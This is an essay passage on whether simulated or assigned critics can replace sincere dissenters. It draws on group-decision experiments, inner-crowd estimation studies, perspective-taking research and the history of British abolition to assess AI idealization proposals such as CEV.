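Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from various organisations into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, while in others one person disagreed with the other two. They also varied whether the groups used a devil's advocate, and examined whether each group looked mainly for information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement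 prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, and the participants' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that in their related research on groups of two to seven people, a devil's advocate reduced the bias, but less than real disagreement did. They also found that the bias was stronger when group members agreed with one another, and that commitment and confidence increased it further. A sincere opponent may make people less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at the other side.

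A sincere dissenter may also look for different information herself. Suppose two managers want to build a warehouse in Leeds and a third prefers Hull. The third has her own reasons to look up Hull's rail links, whether or not her colleagues think she is sincere. A good model of her could do the same if it had access to the information. This advantage depends on what the critic wants to know, and Nemeth's experiment excluded it by giving both kinds of critic the same script.

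Better information only helps if the group uses it. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so members had to pool what they knew to identify the best candidate. This arrangement, called a hidden profile, lets researchers check whether a group chose correctly, which Nemeth could not do with her injury case. In their subtitle, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe dissent as "a facilitator for decision quality".

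Devil's advocates can help with this kind of problem too. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more affective conflict (personal friction), which the paper warns could make a good decision harder to carry out. It adds that the benefit may be smaller if the useful information is better hidden. That would seriously limit a critic who is supposed to bring out what nobody has mentioned, but similar experiments only suggest this effect.

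Earlier research also favoured assigned conflict. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that both techniques had improved group performance compared with relying on experts without any conflict. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also defends a counterproposal. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil’s Advocate?*, took it as established that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. They developed a 26-item measure of people's disposition to dissent, using four studies totalling 1,481 participants. Collins, however, calls the evidence mixed in *Improving deliberation*, a course text.

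Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. A devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. A committee whose members all agree might therefore be wise to appoint an advocate, but these studies give it no reason to replace a sincere dissenter with one.

A group might do best with both sincere dissenters and a devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Groups of three made several decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency was weaker in groups whose members really disagreed and also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role made someone who already had doubts feel free to keep raising them. If so,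 a simulated critic might be most useful when it helps real people object.

### If the listeners do not know

The first proposed mechanism is that listeners discount a critic who is playing a role. Listeners who do not know that a critic is simulated have no reason to discount it for that reason. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people can benefit from a simulated critic, provided they do not know it is simulated.

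Telling listeners that a critic is simulated might remove the benefit even if the simulation is excellent. Suppose the designers of a procedure build a faithful model of a villager who objects to a quarry, and tell the audience that they built it. The listeners know that a real villager holds this opinion, but also that the designers arranged for them to hear it. They are roughly in the position of people who heard a devil's advocate argue what she believed. The comparison is loose, since a model is not a colleague at a keyboard, but it gives some reason to doubt that accuracy would be enough.

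The effect also depends on what the listener knows. Within CEV's simulated society, a vegetarian argues with a dairy farmer because she is a vegetarian, and as far as the farmer knows, nobody asked her to. But if Christiano's isolated deliberator simulates the villager, she knows he is there at her request, and she may find him easier to dismiss than a villager who came uninvited. Even simulated participants who think their peers are sincere might discount them, as some language models do on panels.

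Nemeth describes one kind of pretended dissent that seems to work. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises a company that has its staff write a memo against a stock purchase they have already decided to make. They spend several days on the memo and have to defend it under questioning. She calls the result "like a clone of authentic dissent". This is an anecdote about one company, but it supports Mill's view that a person can put himself through a controversy. Even though the staff know they are arguing against their own decision, serious work may partly make up for the lack of a sincere opponent.

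The second mechanism is that most devil's advocates put in much less work. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue points they did not believe, so their objections could be superficial or unpersuasive. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the role can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group. An advocate who has to keep working with her colleagues may reasonably decide to stop objecting.

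An AI devil's advocate doesn't risk losing friends by dissenting, and it can argue for as long as its designers allow, though that may not be long. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for one that helps a group choose among job applicants. It must identify the group's favourite and challenge that choice "gently but clearly" by giving reasons for a rival. Its message can be no longer than 75 words and must not reveal what type of intervention it is. The AI also may not say which attributes of the applicants matter more.

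The advocate can therefore point out that the group has overlooked somebody's experience, but not that it cares too much about experience. The designers probably had good reasons for this rule, since they didn't want the software to influence the group's standards. But a sincere opponent often objects to those standards, as Hitchens did. She can also keep objecting after the meeting ends, as campaigners against British slavery did for decades.

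The third mechanism is that sincere dissent is itself a sign that something may be wrong. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and an engineer objects to 60 per cent of the flawed plans and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If she objects to a plan, the chance that it is flawed rises from 20 per cent to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 per cent, so her colleagues learn something before she explains her reasons. An assigned advocate objects to every plan, so his objecting leaves the chance at 20 per cent, and his colleagues can learn only from what he says.

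If the advocate's colleagues mistook him for a sincere dissenter who objects as selectively as the engineer, they would raise their estimate to 60 per cent without good reason. They might examine the plan more carefully, which could be useful, but they might also abandon a sound one. Hiding the advocate's role preserves his effect on their confidence but does not make his objection better evidence. The participants in Nemeth's experiments were in this position, since the dissenter they heard would have disagreed with them whatever the merits of the case.

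A critic modelled on a person might do better, because it need not always object. If a model of the engineer objected to the same plans as she does, its objections would be as informative as hers. If it were a poor likeness and objected to 40 per cent of flawed plans and 30 per cent of sound ones, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw only from 20 per cent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.24) = 25 per cent. Someone would have to compare the model with the engineer to find out how well it matched her. The model would also have to be free to stay silent, and a designer who wants a lively debate may not allow that.

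*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes almost the reverse arrangement. Its system presents the opinions of real minority members to the group as its own, to spare those members social pressure. The objection comes from somebody who believes it, but the group does not know that. It therefore lacks the force of a colleague's open disagreement, but it could bring out information that the dissenter would otherwise have kept to herself. She also remains in the room, so she can notice if the group's answer is unsatisfactory and try again.

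An undisclosed simulated critic has no such person behind it, and its effect depends on hiding this. If people learned that some of their critics were simulations, they might start to suspect the others, and a villager who really objected to the quarry might first have to prove that nobody had sent her.

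## Repeated guesses and imagined viewpoints from a single mind

The staff who wrote a memo against their own share purchase were trying to disagree with themselves. Psychologists have measured how much this can help, using questions with known answers, such as the year of a historical event. A person answers twice, and the researchers check whether the average of the two answers is closer to the truth than the first answer.

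Averaging two guesses helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the true figure is 100. Guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, so averaging in the second guess halves the error of the first, even though the second is further from the truth. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, calculate that a second guess on the other side of the truth helps as long as its error is less than three times that of the first. A person can therefore gain from arguing with himself even if his objections are worse than his original opinion, as long as they err in a different direction.

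### Guessing again

A person's second guess is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes because it draws on the same knowledge. Vul and Pashler found in 2008 that averaging a person's two guesses helped more if the person waited before guessing again. They reasoned that the delay makes the guesses more independent. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) write that a replication by Steegen and colleagues confirmed the benefit of waiting, but van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) write in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* that it did not.

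Herzog and Hertwig looked for a way to get the benefit without the wait. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, such as the discovery of electricity. The students did not know they would have to guess again. Fifty of them then looked at their first answers, with instructions to assume each was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new guess. The other 51 simply guessed a second time.

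The first guesses were typically about 131 years out. Averaging in a plain second guess reduced the error by 0.3 per cent, a self-critical second guess by 4.1 per cent, and another student's first guess by 7.1 per cent. The self-critical guesses fell on the other side of the truth from the first guess 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.9 per cent for plain second guesses and 17.6 per cent for another student's. Arguing with oneself therefore reduced the error by a little more than half as much as adding a second person's guess, though it made 12 of the 50 students less accurate.

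The comparison with plain second guesses is less secure than the comparison with another person. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median gain over the 40 questions, so anyone who repeated their first answer on more than half of them scored zero, however much their other answers improved. Students who had to assume they were wrong probably repeated themselves less often, so part of the difference may come from changing more answers rather than from better self-criticism.

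In another study by the same researchers, people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them. Averaging the two forecasts improved accuracy about as much as in the dating experiment. This is close to consulting a simulated critic. The forecasters learned nothing new about the other person, but imagining that person may have reminded them of facts they knew and had not used. An essay from the Association for Psychological Science, *Tap Into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, invites readers to try this by imagining the view of a friend they often disagree with.

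### A million guesses at a casino

Van Dolder and van den Assem studied the question on a much larger scale. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to a Dutch casino chain could guess how many small objects were in a transparent container near the entrance. Those who guessed closest shared a prize of €100,000. Visitors made about 1.2 million guesses across the three contests, and in each year roughly 60,000 people guessed more than once.

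People's guesses of large numbers are sometimes far too high, so van Dolder and van den Assem measured errors on a logarithmic scale, on which guessing double the true number is as bad as guessing half of it. In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses, and 2.47 for the average of each person's two guesses. The other two years showed the same pattern.

They then asked how many different people it would take to match the average of many guesses by one person. Depending on the year and the sample, five guesses by one person were equivalent to single guesses from 1.44 to 1.66 people, and ten were equivalent to 1.63 to 1.96 people. Extrapolating the curve, they estimated that infinitely many guesses would be equivalent to 1.59 to 2.06 people, so one person's unlimited guesses would be about as accurate as the average of one guess each from two people.

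Even this limit somewhat overstates how well a single mind does, because people also learned from one guess to the next. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed that effect by putting each person's guesses in random order, the limit fell to between 1.46 and 1.57 people.

Waiting between guesses did help in these contests. The correlation between two guesses from the same person was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same moment, but about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. The gain from averaging rose from 16–18 per cent to about 30 per cent for guesses more than five weeks apart, though visitors chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. But van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited waiting between guesses, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

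### Why more guesses stop helping

A short calculation explains the limit. Suppose that someone makes n guesses whose errors average out to zero in the long run. Each error has the same variance V, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and each pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of their sum is nV + n(n − 1)rV. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

V(r + (1 − r)/n)

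As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. If r is 0.6, two guesses give 0.8V, ten give 0.64V and infinitely many give 0.6V. Two people whose errors are independent give 0.5V with one guess each.

The correlation r is the share of the variance that comes from errors a person repeats in every guess, such as always underestimating the depth of the container. In the casino data, these constant personal errors had about twice the variance of the random noise from guess to guess, so r is about two-thirds. Infinitely many guesses by one person are therefore worth one guess each from 1/r independent people, or about one and a half, which agrees with the estimates from the randomly ordered guesses.

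The formula assumes that all the guesses are equally accurate and equally correlated, and the comparison also assumes that the two people's errors are independent. Real people's errors are partly correlated too, because they went to similar schools and read the same news. If two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their guesses gives 0.6V, the same as infinitely many guesses by one person. If the correlation is 0.3, the average gives 0.65V, slightly worse than one person guessing ten times. A large enough crowd still does better than one person, because with a correlation of 0.3 its average approaches 0.3V, half the 0.6V limit for one person's guesses.

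A bias shared by every guess never averages out. If everyone tends to guess too high by an amount b, the expected squared error of the average is b² + V(r + (1 − r)/n), and consulting more people reduces only the second part. The casino crowd's average, calculated on the logarithmic scale from more than 360,000 guesses each year, was 19 per cent too low in 2013, 32 per cent too low in 2014 and 86 per cent too high in 2015. Anyone who had learned from the first two contests to adjust the crowd's answer upwards would have made the 2015 answer worse. Similarly, if everyone alive makes the same moral mistake, a procedure that starts from their views has no dissenting view that could reveal the mistake.

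### Imagining another person's opinion

Unlike the casino visitors, who had to estimate a fact, someone who imagines a critic has to estimate what another person thinks. Goodin's defence of internal deliberation depends on people being reasonably good at this. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people get better at it when they try to imagine the other person's perspective. When the researchers described some of the experiments to 336 people online, about 68 per cent predicted that this would improve accuracy.

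In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos, saying what emotion a face showed, whether a smile was genuine or whether somebody was lying. In the next nine, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner or of a stranger they had just met, such as which films the other person would like. Some participants were told to imagine being the other person, while others received no special instructions or could use any strategy they liked.

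Instructing people to imagine the other person's perspective made them slightly less accurate on average across all 25 experiments, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The harm was inconsistent between experiments, and some measures of accuracy showed no clear difference, so it is safer to conclude only that the instruction did not help.

This happened even though people tried to follow the instruction. In the experiments with strangers' pictures, they reported trying harder to take the other person's perspective, and they took longer to answer. They also became less egocentric. In one test, participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue box and goes outside, after which her sister moves it to a red one. Those who imagined being the girl thought it less likely that she would look in the red box, where only they and the sister knew it was.

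Being less egocentric makes people more accurate about others only if they replace their own opinion with a better guide. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had simply assumed that their spouses agreed with them. A designer who tries not to assume that a farmer thinks like him may rely instead on something he once read about farmers, and predict the farmer's views less accurately.

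The final experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, for example about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent that time asking their partner about all the statements, or only the even-numbered or odd-numbered ones. Those who asked heard the answers in words, so they still had to predict the number their partner would choose on a seven-point scale.

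| What the predictor did | Average error in points | Exactly right out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

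On average, predictors thought they had 13.71 statements exactly right when they had only 6.20. Those who had asked about everything had just heard the answers, so they were unsurprisingly much more accurate than those who had imagined their partner's day, but they did not rate their confidence reliably higher. The people who imagined overestimated their score by more than nine statements, compared with fewer than eight for those who used any strategy, although overconfidence did not differ significantly across the five groups overall.

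Imagining another person's viewpoint made people less confident when they judged strangers from pictures, but had no reliable effect on confidence in the nine experiments that followed. In those experiments people were very overconfident with or without the instruction to imagine, perhaps because they already knew something about the other person. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, reports that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. The isolated deliberator who imagines the villager and feels that she has understood him therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

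Asking may also have changed the opinions of the people who asked. After discussing all 20 statements, predictors' own opinions were closer to their partners' (a correlation of 0.44) than in the group that could use any strategy (0.31). Eyal and colleagues suspect that the partners had influenced them. If so, five minutes with a real person changed predictors' opinions in a way that imagining that person could not be relied on to do, though such influence can also be for the worse.

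Imagining people could still be useful. Even the participants without special instructions had to predict somebody's mind, so the experiments did not compare thinking about the other person with not thinking about them. Eyal and colleagues accept that a politician who would otherwise forget about the citizens a policy affects might benefit from considering what he already knows about them. This is a large part of what Goodin hopes for. But if the politician is wrong about the citizens' views, thinking harder about them will probably not correct him.

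In *Be Mindwise*, Epley warns that taking the other side's perspective can polarise people already in conflict, and he recommends asking and listening instead.

### From facts and preferences to values

These experiments had clear standards of accuracy because the container held a definite number of objects and each partner wrote down a definite answer. The question of whether a quarry company should dig up a sacred hill may have no definite answer to check against, so the results apply only partly to such questions.

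These results apply best to the facts that a moral argument relies on. The deliberator may need to know whether the villagers would accept money for the hill, and Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that she would do much better to ask them than to imagine being one of them. Their answer would let her consider the attachment they actually have, though it would not settle whether that attachment ought to stop the quarry.

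Averaging is harder to apply to values. If one person thinks nobody should touch the hill and another thinks the company should be allowed to remove all of it, removing half might seem wrong to both. When two casino visitors disagree about the number of chips, at least one must be mistaken, but the nun and the sailor may value different lives without either being mistaken. Averaging their differences as if they were errors would assume one right answer for both.

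In another respect, the formula is too pessimistic about a single mind, because a good argument does not have to be averaged with bad ones. If someone raises a hundred objections to her own plan and one exposes a contradiction, she can keep that one and discard the rest. Repeated self-criticism can therefore be very useful for finding objections that are hard to think of but easy to check.

Repeated attempts are less useful when a person needs good judgment to recognise a good objection, as the isolated deliberator does with the villager's objection. Each new attempt relies on the same judgment, much as each new guess at the casino relies on the same eyesight.

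Van Dolder and van den Assem add that all their participants could look at the same container, so personal errors came only from how people understood the task, how they saw the objects and how good they were at geometry. They expect personal errors to have more sources in other settings, which would make one person's repeated guesses even less useful compared with other people's. Moral questions seem likely to be one of those settings, since people who disagree about them have often lived very different lives.

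### A simulator with better data

A simulator inside an idealization procedure might have far more information than a husband imagining his wife's day. In the couples experiment, new information helped, but effort alone did not. A simulator with a detailed record of what someone has said and done would in this respect be more like the partner who asked than the one who imagined.

A simulator might also infer opinions that are missing from the record. Asking about half of the survey's statements improved predictions only for that half, because the statements were deliberately unrelated. Many real opinions are related. Someone's views on wages, for instance, may be a good predictor of her views on rents, and a simulator that had studied millions of people could use such patterns better than her neighbours could. Its predictions would be worst where she did not fit the patterns, as is likely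 when she raises an objection that nobody else has thought of.

Under the formula, correlated errors do not automatically make such a simulator worse than real people. Suppose each simulated critic has an error variance of only 0.2V, where V is the variance for a real person, but the simulated critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the same system produces them all. Averaging them cannot bring the variance below 0.18V, however many there are. Five independent people would reach 0.2V and six would reach about 0.17V, so the simulation would be better than five people and worse than six. If real people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, no number of people would match the simulation.

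These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If each simulated critic were only as accurate as a real person, the same correlation would leave the simulated crowd at 0.9V, barely better than one of its members. Experiments with panels of language models give some idea of how alike simulated participants can be. The calculation also leaves out any bias the simulator gives all its critics. For example, if the simulator made everyone slightly too willing to accept money for things they love, a million simulated villagers would agree on a price, which would make the price look well supported.

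Real villagers could reveal that mistake by refusing the money. More generally, designers could ask a sample of people for their opinions, withhold the answers from the simulator, and see how well it predicted them. They would then have a measured error rate instead of relying on the simulator's confidence or their own. But this would test only predictions of what people think now. CEV also depends on what people would think after fifty years of learning and growing up together, and the designers have nobody to ask about that.

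## How minds were changed about British slavery

Historians can study people who went through fifty years of moral argument over British slavery. In 1780 Britain's slave trade was flourishing, and most of the public took it for granted. In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in the empire. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would foresee moral shocks of this kind, which raises the question of what the critics of slavery contributed that slaveholders could not have worked out for themselves.

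### Anderson on power and contention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people with power over others are bad at judging how they use it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she uses "simulated deliberation" to describe what philosophers do when they consult their intuitions. They imagine a choice and its consequences, and notice how they react. She thinks this can tell them a little. But people often regret real decisions they thought about carefully, and they take imaginary decisions less seriously than real ones. She is talking about individual philosophers, so her criticism applies to a computer model of a society only if the model has the same faults.

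One of those faults is bias. Agnes Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* summarises Anderson's argument that people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it hard to tell what they want from what is right. They bend the facts or the moral principle to suit themselves, often without noticing. Anderson's example is the Marquis de Condorcet, the mathematician whose argument about majorities Rawls distrusted. He believed that slavery violated universal human rights, but he wanted to end it over several decades. He imagined that freed slaves would take revenge and the colonies would collapse, and that the masters could teach the slaves to use freedom responsibly, although he knew that masters raped, robbed and murdered.

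Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, and Anderson takes the contrast with his position on slavery as a sign of bias. The comparison is good because the man and the principle are the same in both cases, but it isn't conclusive, since he expected violence only in the case of slavery. However, he made that forecast without contact with enslaved people, who would suffer if he was wrong.

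Anderson's remedy is contention, in which people complain about the rules imposed on them, demand new ones and disrupt the old ones. Disruption makes complaints harder for the powerful to ignore, and it also provides evidence. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

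Argument alone sometimes had little effect. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina minister who owned slaves and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook's criticism of slavery and was shaken to find that he could not refute it without rejecting his republican principles, but for the time being he went on justifying slavery.

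Anderson also has to explain how anyone can know that the change in opinion was an improvement. In the abstract of a talk, *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (Anderson, 2013), she asks how people can claim moral progress without assuming that their current beliefs are right. In the podcast she compares contention to blinding in a medical trial. Blinding does not guarantee a true result, but it removes a known source of error, so the result deserves more confidence.

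### From the Quakers to the 1833 Act

People objected to slavery long before there was a movement against it. The Open University mentions calls for abolition by Jean Bodin in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s. According to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*, the English preacher Richard Baxter called slave traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians", and Samuel Sewall published America's first antislavery tract in 1700. Most Christians still accepted slavery. The evangelist George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of slave-owners in the American South but owned more than fifty slaves in Georgia.

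The Quaker dissenters, who included Benjamin Lay and John Woolman, therefore did not contribute a new objection. The Open University credits Woolman and his fellow Quakers with the first organised and principled critique of slavery in Britain. They were criticising their own community, since Quakers had owned slaves since arriving in the Americas. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why they succeeded in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Quakers had no fixed theology and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. They also distrusted wealth and opposed violence, and slavery used violence to produce a great deal of wealth. Purists made slaveholding a test of whether someone was a proper Quaker.

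Lay and Woolman contributed mainly by persisting, in a community where persistent critics could be taken seriously. This is the most encouraging episode in the history of abolition for an idealization procedure, because a community that included slaveholders changed its mind by applying values it already had. But the slaveholders had to go on sharing a religious society with people who told them they were wrong, so they did not change their minds through private reflection.

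A national campaign began in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society to abolish the slave trade. By 1788, according to Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery*, between 60,000 and 100,000 people had sent 103 petitions to Parliament, and many people refused to buy sugar from the West Indian plantations. These critics had the power to publicise their objections and withhold their custom. Brown says that the campaign tried to make visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". Its best-known picture showed the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold. An idealization that included vivid acquaintance with the facts, as Carlsmith's list does, might have had a similar effect on a planter. Parliament outlawed the British slave trade in 1807.

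Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy and later bought his freedom, published his autobiography in 1789. He could tell his white allies things they didn't know, and he was unlikely to share all their mistakes. They needed this help because, according to Brown, none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. The campaign's official seal, which Josiah Wedgwood's pottery firm designed in 1787, shows a kneeling slave asking, "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The kneeling man is a scripted critic, since his allies chose both his question and his posture. According to Tam's summary of Anderson, black abolitionists corrected white abolitionists who thought they owed slaves sympathy and protection. The black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights instead.

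Many abolitionists expected slavery to decline once the slave trade ended, but it didn't. They then tried to make slavery less harsh, but Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate meaningfully. Some campaigners went on to call for gradual, and later immediate, emancipation.

On Christmas Day 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica began a revolt that drew in up to 60,000 of the island's 300,000 slaves. Their leader, Samuel Sharpe, was an enslaved Baptist deacon. The rebels had been following the campaign in London and had originally planned a peaceful general strike. The colony suppressed the revolt in eleven days, with at least 307 casualties among the rebels and 14 on its own side.

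The revolt is the clearest case of critics using their power to refuse, since a plantation could not run without them. But refusal had not been enough before. More than 1,100 rebels died in Tacky's Revolt, which began in Jamaica in 1760, and no national campaign against slavery began in Britain for another 27 years. By 1831 the British public was ready to respond, but it responded to the treatment of missionaries as well as to the slaves. Haigh (2020) concludes that news of white colonists persecuting missionaries after the revolt, together with the missionaries' own speaking tour, did much to move evangelical opinion before the final vote.

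The Slavery Abolition Act became law in August 1833 and took effect a year later. Its full title promises compensation to "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves", but promises the slaves only freedom and the promotion of their "Industry". John Gladstone, a merchant and the father of a future prime minister, was awarded £105,781, according to Powell (2023) in *William Gladstone and the Question of Slavery, 1832–33*. The critics had gained enough power to abolish slavery, but the owners still had a great deal of influence over the terms.

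### Extrapolating the planters

Suppose an idealization procedure built in 1780 had used only the West Indian planters, the slave merchants and their allies in Parliament as its extrapolation base. These people could already read the central objection to slavery, so the procedure's designers would not have needed to discover it. The preacher John Wesley had published an attack on the trade in 1774, and the Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery* notes that it appealed directly to captains, merchants and slave-owners to repent. An old legal defence of slavery was that slaves were prisoners of war whose captors had spared their lives. Brown says that by the middle of the century people saw this as a convenient fiction.

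In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, while the British blamed American plantation owners. Brown takes this as evidence that both sides knew slavery was wrong. He thinks people often hold a value without acting on it, and compares slavery to eating meat, which he believes people know is cruel but do anyway.

An idealization procedure might close this gap better than a pamphlet could. It might turn a planter who already suspected that slavery was wrong into an abolitionist, just as CEV leaves Fred's plan to kill Steve out of his volition. But the planter could also relieve his discomfort by finding better excuses. Ryrie (2022) describes Protestants who were deeply uneasy about the slave trade and came to think it was their duty to work with it as a fact of life, even at the cost of their own moral purity. Noticing a change in public morals didn't necessarily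 convert people either. Petley, in *British links and the West Indian proslavery argument*, quotes the planter Bryan Edwards, who observed in a proslavery book in 1793 that "the age itself is hourly improving in humanity".

Other objections depended on testimony, because a planter did not accurately know what his slaves wanted. Even white abolitionists misunderstood what freed people wanted after emancipation. When freed people refused to work long hours and food production fell, many whites concluded that freed people were unfit for freedom. Tam reports Anderson's explanation that the freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They also wanted to be their own bosses, which was the ideal of freedom the white observers claimed to hold.

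If the procedure gave the planters every relevant fact, it would also have to tell them what slavery was like for the slaves. The designers could learn this only by asking the slaves or modelling them well, so people excluded from the base (the group whose wishes are extrapolated) would still supply evidence. That is better than leaving them out entirely, but it would not give them a say in the result. An extrapolated planter might know exactly how much a woman hated cutting his cane and still decide that his income mattered more. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate her wishes as well as his.

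The demand for immediate freedom took no special knowledge to state. In 1824 the Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick put it in the title of a pamphlet, *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. But the planters lost little by leaving it unanswered until their slaves stopped work and the British public took notice. Simulated planters have no harvest to lose, and although the procedure's designers could simulate a strike or give the demand extra weight, they would first have to believe that the planters were wrong to leave it unanswered.

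### Whether reflection could have done it sooner

A defender of idealization can fairly reply that the real critics took a long time, since the Act took effect 47 years after the campaign began. Cambridge Papers estimates that by 1807 British ships had carried about three million slaves to the Americas. If a procedure could have reached the right answer in 1780, and somebody had acted on it, many people would have been spared.

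The defender can add that slavery survived mainly because it was profitable. If the planters had known all the facts and had no financial interest in slavery, they might have had little reason left to defend it. Brown himself says it takes no great moral insight to see that treating a person as a thing is wrong. Heyrick came to demand immediate abolition without having been a slave, so not all white reformers were limited to a gradual timetable like Condorcet's.

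John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, is a difficult case for this argument. He had captained a slave ship, so he knew the facts first-hand. In a confession published in 1788, he said he had found the work disagreeable but had felt no moral scruples about it. He had left the sea and become a clergyman many years earlier, so he no longer depended on the trade for his income. Yet according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

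Newton is only one case, and he may still have had his self-respect to protect after his income stopped depending on the trade. But knowledge and a change of career apparently weren't enough to change his mind, and he also needed to live among people who were shocked by what he had done. CEV's condition that people "had grown up farther together" might provide such people, but a model containing only planters and merchants would have to generate a critic like Woolman itself.

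Removing self-interest is also hard, because the designers have to decide which interests distort judgment. If they ignored everyone with something to gain or lose, they would ignore the slaves along with the owners. If they ignored only the owners' profits, they would already be assuming that those profits were a bias rather than a property right, which was part of the dispute. As late as 1823, a speaker in the Commons debate recorded in Hansard called the planters who had inherited their estates unfortunate, because their predecessors had been tempted into an investment then considered moral.

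Readers today should be cautious about any certainty they feel that a well-informed planter would have freed his slaves. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, finds it hard to believe that anyone now thinks slavery is wrong mainly because they reflected on it and found the idea reasonable. In Smyth's view, people inherit the belief from a long social history. If Smyth is right, a designer's confidence that the procedure would have worked without the abolitionists is partly a result of their influence.

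### Money, honour and revolt

Anderson's inference depends on why Britain changed, which historians have long debated. Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* gave economic interest a central role, and in 2002 the economic historian Joseph Inikori wrote that the main arguments for this view had held up over time. Tam, however, writes that historians widely accept that Parliament did not pass the 1807 law out of national economic interest. The timing supports her, since Brown notes that the movement arose when the trade was at its height. The people of Manchester also campaigned repeatedly against the slave trade, even though they profited greatly from it.

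Economic interest could still have affected how easily Britain gave way. Animal Charity Evaluators suggests that few people in Britain expected abolition to be catastrophic for their society as a whole, whereas many in the American South had much greater fears. If Parliament listened partly because Britain had less to lose, the British case is weaker evidence that contention can correct people whose whole way of life is at stake.

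Tam objects that Britons had long known slavery was wrong, so the campaign against the trade did not need to correct a moral error. It persuaded them that tolerating the trade was incompatible with national honour, and so changed what they expected of one another. She also points out that most campaigners were white Britons and that slaves in the colonies did not take part equally or directly. Equiano's book shows that the exclusion was not total, but one celebrated author did not make participation equal. The Jamaican rebels fit Anderson's account much better, though they acted 24 years after the law Tam discusses.

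If Tam is right, the critics of the slave trade mattered less for finding the truth than for getting people to act on it. A simulated critic might then repeat Sewall's objection perfectly and have no more effect than Sewall did. An AI that acted on the procedure's conclusion would not need to persuade anybody. But if that conclusion were Condorcet's, the AI could also act on it without persuading anybody, and would keep people enslaved for decades because of a bad forecast.

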